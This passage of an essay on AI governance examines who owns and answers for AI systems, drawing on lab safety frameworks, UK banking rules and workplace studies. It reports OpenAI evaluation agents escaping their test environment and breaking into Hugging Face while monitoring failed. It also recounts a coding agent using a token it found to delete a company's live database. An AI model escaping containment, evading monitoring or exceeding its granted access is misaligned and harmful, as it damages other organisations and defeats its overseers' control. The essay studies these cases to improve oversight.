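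Google's arrangement is the hardest to judge from outside. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls the framework's new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A forum approves releases, but outsiders can't easily tell who would have to explain a bad release.

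Deciding as a group has a good case behind it, since hardly anyone is an expert in biology, computer security and the behaviour of AI models at once. The drawback is again the bystander effect. Requiring one member to sign the decision would keep most of the group's expertise and still give others a specific person to ask about it.

### Models that never leave the company

A rule about releases doesn't cover a model that the company doesn't plan to release. Such a model can still cause harm, because employees use it for research and give it access to internal systems.

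Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or automated research than models it has already analysed. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company has 30 days to publish after deciding that a model qualifies, so the model may be in use for a month before anyone outside can read about its risks, or longer if staff are slow to decide.

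OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at its highest capability level. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release decision would not have prevented the incident. OpenAI has since extended its plans to earlier stages. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a laboratory should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

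### Dissolved teams and departing leaders

A framework assigns duties to posts and committees that people have to fill. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since 2024. The table lists changes reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Superalignment team dissolves after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leave |
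| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team dissolves when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team after 16 months; its leader, Joshua Achiam, becomes "chief futurist" and later leaves |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led safety teams, leaves |
| By mid-August 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, have left; safety teams report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety |

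In 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how to keep AI safe when it is much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised computing power. Outsiders also find it harder to check a pledge to a team once the team is disbanded, because they don't know whose budget to look at.

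The evidence that safety got worse is mostly the judgement of people who left, since these staffing changes don't show it on their own. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded at the time that the company had a lot more to do and would do it. In autumn 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

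Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and stayed. Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. People with similar access can evidently disagree about whether to leave. Former employees may know about problems that the company hasn't disclosed, though those who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical of the staff.

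Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, justified the latest reorganisation by telling employees that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics quoted by The Next Web reply that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Both may be right, because working beside the developers gives safety staff better knowledge of a model, while reporting to a research leader may weaken their authority to stop it. US bank regulators drew a similar distinction when they asked for validators independent enough to challenge a model's developers.

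According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ over whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team.

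The answer affects who would notice a risk that doesn't fit within one subject. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, whereas OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does. But the reply didn't name a head of Preparedness, who is among those able to propose changes to OpenAI's safety rules under its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If that post is empty, OpenAI needs to fill it or update the document.

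### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI researchers ran the evaluation, separate security staff responded to alerts, and a third group had noticed odd behaviour weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these groups by what they did and doesn't identify one person who was responsible for the evaluation as a whole.

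| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access by agents | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed | Security staff opened an incident and repaired it; evaluations later resumed |
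| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, unaware of its own role |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Staff began to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | Investigators found the link to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public the next day |

The main break-in began on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

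OpenAI had plenty of capable staff, and several of them saw part of the problem in time, but it was nobody's job to put the parts together. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that this kind of agent behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. This is also a reason to be wary of dividing responsibility for risks by subject, because a problem that involves both misalignment and hacking needs an owner before anyone has decided how to classify it.

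OpenAI says software it uses elsewhere to read models' reasoning would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, although OpenAI had by then improved some of its monitoring methods with hindsight from the incident. But better software might not have been enough, since people received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the evaluation and let the run continue.

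The changes to decision-making may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes stopping the default, as an expiry date on an agent's access does. If OpenAI had classed the June alert as severe under this rule, the responders would have had to pause the run, because they had found that the activity was real.

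Other parts of the plan were still promises in August. OpenAI said it would specify which teams must join a response and who has the authority to make major decisions, such as isolating a system or approving its return to service. As in its account of the flattering ChatGPT update, it didn't say who those people would be. In September the company disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). More disclosures could mean that more is going wrong or that staff are now better at reporting problems.

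METR, an independent evaluator, reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had been incomplete in July. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's central allegation, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has decided whether it was. The warnings in May and June will probably matter to the case, since it is harder to call an event unforeseeable if employees had seen early signs of it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of those signs. It could still argue that staff couldn't reasonably have predicted an attack on another company from what they knew then.

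### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

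The 15-day reporting period begins when the company discovers the incident. A company that never recognises an incident has nothing to report, and one that recognises it slowly gains time. The definition of a critical incident is also fairly narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A serious break-in at another company could fall outside both descriptions.

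SB 53's specific whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give those safety employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Anthropic's policy goes further in one respect, because it lets any member of staff report a suspected violation. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

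New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, though the publicity might.

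Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect on the same day, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Their value will depend on what auditors examine. Auditors would learn little about ownership by only confirming that a committee met, and more by asking each member of the on-call staff, "Who can stop a training run tonight?" and comparing the answers.

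SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its internal governance, but the company chooses the arrangement and doesn't have to name an individual responsible for safety. OpenAI's framework assigns compliance with the California law to one company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and its duties under the EU's code of practice for AI models to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited. The duties described above for New York and Illinois also fall on the developer as a company. A state therefore knows which company it can sue, but these rules don't identify a person for an engineer to contact. British banking supervisors, by contrast, expect each model's owner to be an individual. The states could ask for the same without prescribing how a laboratory organises its work, since Anthropic already has a roughly similar post, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

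## When a named owner lacks control

British supervisors expect each model's owner to be an individual. The usual reason for naming one person is the bystander effect. A parliamentary commission on UK banking after the 2008 financial crisis found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's conclusion that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere".

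With one owner, anyone who notices a fault knows whom to call, and the owner has a stronger reason to maintain the system. Suppose a day of testing now would prevent five days of repairs next year. A sole owner who does the testing saves four days overall. If ten people share the repairs equally, whoever does the testing spends a day to save half a day of their own time, so each of them will probably skip it. In the trial at Meta, naming one reviewer sped up code reviews, which suggests that naming someone affects how soon people act.

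But the owner can act on this incentive only if they can control the system. Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental platform PocketOS, had about as much authority over his company's software as anyone could. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how he gave a coding agent a routine task in a test environment in April 2026. The agent hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. This destroyed the company's live database and its backups. Thirty hours later, Crane was still restoring service. His authority didn't help, presumably because he didn't know the agent could reach the token.

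### The moral crumple zone and the problem of many hands

Crane could at least change how his company used agents, but many people who take the blame for a system can't change anything about it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

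One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

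Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied how people explained them, so the paper doesn't show how often people blame the wrong person. Another limit is that the operators it describes were in the control room, while the registered owner of an AI agent may be in a different building. The idea still fits nominal owners well, because investigators will look for a name and find one in the register. This matters for reliability if they then stop looking for causes. The official inquiry into Three Mile Island kept looking, and also called for better control-room design.

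The opposite mistake is to hold nobody responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, whose actions depend on training data, design choices and live inputs that no one person fully controls.

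Naming an owner is a reasonable answer to this problem as long as it assigns future work and isn't used to decide who caused past failures. The head of customer service can have the job of keeping the refund agent accurate without being at fault for an error that began in the AI company's model. The owner becomes a crumple zone when an employer or a court treats being listed in the register as proof of fault.

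Management advice hasn't resolved this tension. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% agreed and 17% disagreed. The article reporting the results tells organisations to name a human accountable for every decision, but also to govern the whole system, so that developers and the company using the agent share responsibility. SmarterArticles objects that companies may stop after naming someone, because that is far easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. The vote doesn't show whether named owners prevent failures, because the experts were judging a statement about agents.

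### Workers who defend decisions they didn't make

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about AI systems they used regularly. They found three arrangements:

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, as in radiology | The worker | Check the AI's suggestion and answer for the decision |
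| Arbiter, as in lending | The AI | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager, as in shift scheduling | The AI, by default | Follow its output or justify doing otherwise |

The lending staff were in the most awkward position. One worker described two friends in very similar situations, of whom the system approved one and refused the other, and the worker could only apologise. Two branch managers had seen customers go bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but the system gave the managers little opportunity to record this or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for outcomes that a system now decides.

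The asymmetry is unfair to the workers, and it may also hide faults. Frequent overrides can be a sign to a bank that a model needs revision, but the sign never appears if staff can't override the model, and staff who have to defend themselves each time will override it too rarely. A recruiting director told the researchers that once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". A company with such a system could easily mistake a low override rate for accuracy.

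The sample is small, and each arrangement came from a different sector, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of the sector. The researchers also didn't check whether the disputed decisions were wrong. A longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, summarised by SmarterArticles, also found that workers were expected to defend AI decisions they hadn't made. If workers stopped learning from the people affected by those decisions, having to justify the AI often became pressure to agree with it.

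### The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

A law could avoid the crumple zone by naming people who do have power. The UK has tried this in finance since March 2016, first with banks and later with insurers and most other financial firms. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and one role covers a firm's internal operations and technology. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business, so a failure isn't automatically a breach. Firms must also certify every year that other staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. The certification requirement covered about 139,000 people in June 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025).

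People in the industry mostly say that the regime changed behaviour. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms reported an improvement, and some firms said that handovers between senior staff had got better. The PRA advises caution about these results because it was questioning firms it supervises. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 or so firms surveyed were less than 10% of those the regime covers.

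A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who said yes rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the respondents weren't describing their own conduct to their regulator, but the survey's coverage widened over those years and there was no comparison group. Pay data are less encouraging, because although firms reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut somebody's variable pay, the PRA couldn't confirm that the regime had increased such cuts.

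The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime jointly, and neither has punished many people under it. The table combines the PRA's figures with FCA figures from Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* and, for 2026, from AML Intelligence.

| Measure | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| PRA investigations into individuals | January 2016 to late 2020 | 26 |
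| Disciplinary cases against senior managers that firms reported to the PRA | About 4.5 years to October 2020 | 16, among about 7,850 senior roles |
| FCA investigations under the regime | March 2016 to September 2020 | 34, of which 11 closed without action and one led to a fine |
| FCA enforcement operations open, of all kinds | 31 March 2026 | 127, involving 218 individuals and 108 firms |

Fewer than 1% of the FCA's new cases in the latest year were solely against individuals. Some of the fines on individuals had nothing to do with running a system. Jones reports that the first went to Barclays' chief executive in 2018, over an attempt to unmask a whistleblower. Saunders describes a more recent fine of £99,600 for a chief executive who failed to tell the FCA about three matters. The case closest to ownership came in 2023, when the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620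 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The PRA said he hadn't done enough to check that the supplier was ready. A named technology owner can therefore be penalized when a supplier fails, but only over checks the owner had the power to make.

Low enforcement could mean that the regime is ineffective or that it prevents misconduct. The senior insiders interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) were divided. Some saw more careful decisions and better records, while others saw managers calling in lawyers and avoiding risk to protect themselves. When the regime began, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were turning down senior roles or playing down their importance. That would defeat the regime's purpose, because the person with the real influence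 would no longer have the duty. Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought the regime had had little effect on recruitment, so the problem may have faded.

None of this evidence covers outages or faulty models. Banks came under the regime in 2016 but most asset managers only in December 2019, so researchers could look for an effect by comparing how the two groups' rates of serious technology failures changed between those dates. Insurers would make a poorer comparison because they already had a similar regime for senior managers.

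AI will make "reasonable steps" harder to judge. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July. None of the responses to the review argued for changing who is accountable. But the review found that when AI acts within set limits and people only monitor it, a senior manager may be clearly accountable and still struggle to exercise control or prove that anyone had it. Meanwhile, the government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. A bill before Parliament in July would remove the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities, which record who owns what, and let the regulators decide when to ask for them.

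### How many systems one person can own

Senior people have authority but little time. Deloitte asks how many agents one person can manage and be accountable for, and leaves the question open. A rough answer needs only four numbers:

$$\text{systems per owner} = \frac{T}{r + ph}$$

Here *T* is the hours the owner has each month for this work, *r* is the hours of routine review per system, *p* is the number of incidents per system per month, and *h* is the hours each incident takes.

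The manager who inherited 60 agents from departing staff would need 30 hours a month, almost a fifth of a 160-hour working month, to give each agent a 30-minute monthly review. If each agent also has one six-hour incident a year, the manager will face five incidents a month on average, which take another 30 hours. Each agent therefore takes an hour a month, so a manager who can spare ten hours a month can look after only ten of them.

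Averages also understate the problem, because agents can fail at the same time. If all 60 use the same rented model and the AI company withdraws it, testing each one for six hours takes 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

Half an hour of review doesn't provide much assurance either. Suppose the manager spends a minute on each of 30 randomly chosen decisions by the refund agent, which handles 10,000 claims a month. If 1% of its decisions are wrong, it makes 100 errors a month, but the chance that the sample contains at least one is only 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 26%. A careful review would therefore find nothing wrong in about three months out of four.

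The manager could do better by giving more time to the agents that could do the most harm. With ten hours, they could spend two hours on each of the four agents that move money or handle sensitive data, and two minutes on each of the other 56. Two minutes is enough to ask whether anyone still wants the agent, and retiring the unwanted ones frees time for the rest. Scheduled reviews will still miss some agents. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, quotes a security executive who points out that an agent that exists for only a minute will never appear in a quarterly review. For these agents, the owner's time is better spent on the template that creates them and the permissions they receive.

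### One owner, a deputy, a rotation or a split

A company can also share the work among several people. Each arrangement has its own weak point:

| Arrangement | Someone leaves | An alert arrives at night | Interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner | The system is an orphan until somebody appoints a successor | It may wait until morning | The owner decides alone and may favour their own targets |
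| Owner with a deputy | The deputy takes over and needs a new deputy | The two can take turns, which is tiring | The deputy can object but often reports to the owner |
| Team rotation | The others carry on, unless a reorganisation dissolves the team | Somebody is on duty but may barely know the system | Nobody in particular has to settle it |
| Separate business and technical owners | One role is empty, and the other owner should notice | The technical owner can act but may not know what customers need | The disagreement is visible, but somebody must break the tie |

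A single owner works best for a system that runs only in office hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week is on duty for 24% of the week, so if faults occur at random, about three quarters will begin while the owner is off duty. Adding a deputy is the cheapest improvement and also helps with absences. Even the UK regime, which emphasizes approved individuals, lets a firm use an unapproved stand-in for up to 12 weeks when a senior manager is unexpectedly away.

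On-call rotations cover nights well, but they are prone to the problem the parliamentary commission complained about. Collective ownership of code can work when an expert reviews each change. A rotation similarly needs one member who answers for the system between alerts, fixes recurring faults and decides when to retire it.

The refund agent would suit split ownership. The head of customer service could own the refund policy, including the $200 limit, while an IT engineer owns the agent's access and repairs. Their interests will sometimes conflict. If the engineer suspects duplicate payments in the week before Christmas, customer service will want to keep the agent running because the queue is long. A sensible rule is that either owner can stop the agent but both must agree to restart it, because a delayed refund is easier to fix than money paid to a fraudster. This rule would be dangerous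 for a hospital alarm, where stopping can do more harm than running with a fault. Either owner of the alarm should be able to switch to a backup, but not to silence the alarm without one.

### What an owner needs at minimum

Any of these arrangements can still produce owners in name only. To avoid that, an owner needs at least information, time, a successor and the authority to stop the system.

The operators at Three Mile Island had authority but lacked good information, and they shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The owner of the refund agent needs good information too, and should be able to say, without asking anyone, how many refunds the agent paid last month and how many in a checked sample were wrong.

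The lending staff had the reverse problem. They had information about their customers that the system lacked, but couldn't act on it. An owner needs at least the authority to stop a system, even without the skill to repair it, because stopping it can limit the harm while the owner looks for someone to fix it. If the system is a fast agent, the owner also needs the authority to set limits in advance. Nobody could have been expected to catch PocketOS's agent after it found the token and before it used it, but the token's permissions could have been restricted beforehand.

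The owner's workload has to include time for the system, with other work removed to make room. The owner also needs a successor, because the other three conditions lapse when the owner leaves. A shutdown drill would show whether the successor has the right access.

Few people meet all these conditions by default. Senior managers usually have the authority but lack the time and detailed knowledge, while the people who know a system well are often too junior to stop it. A company can fix this by giving a junior owner the power to stop the system, or by giving a senior owner a delegate who watches it and reports problems. The UK regime allows the second approach if senior managers take reasonable steps when they delegate.

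A prospective owner who lacks one of the four should be able to decline the role in writing, leaving responsibility with the manager who could have supplied it. That manager would then have a reason to grant the access or the hours, because otherwise they would have to answer for the system personally.
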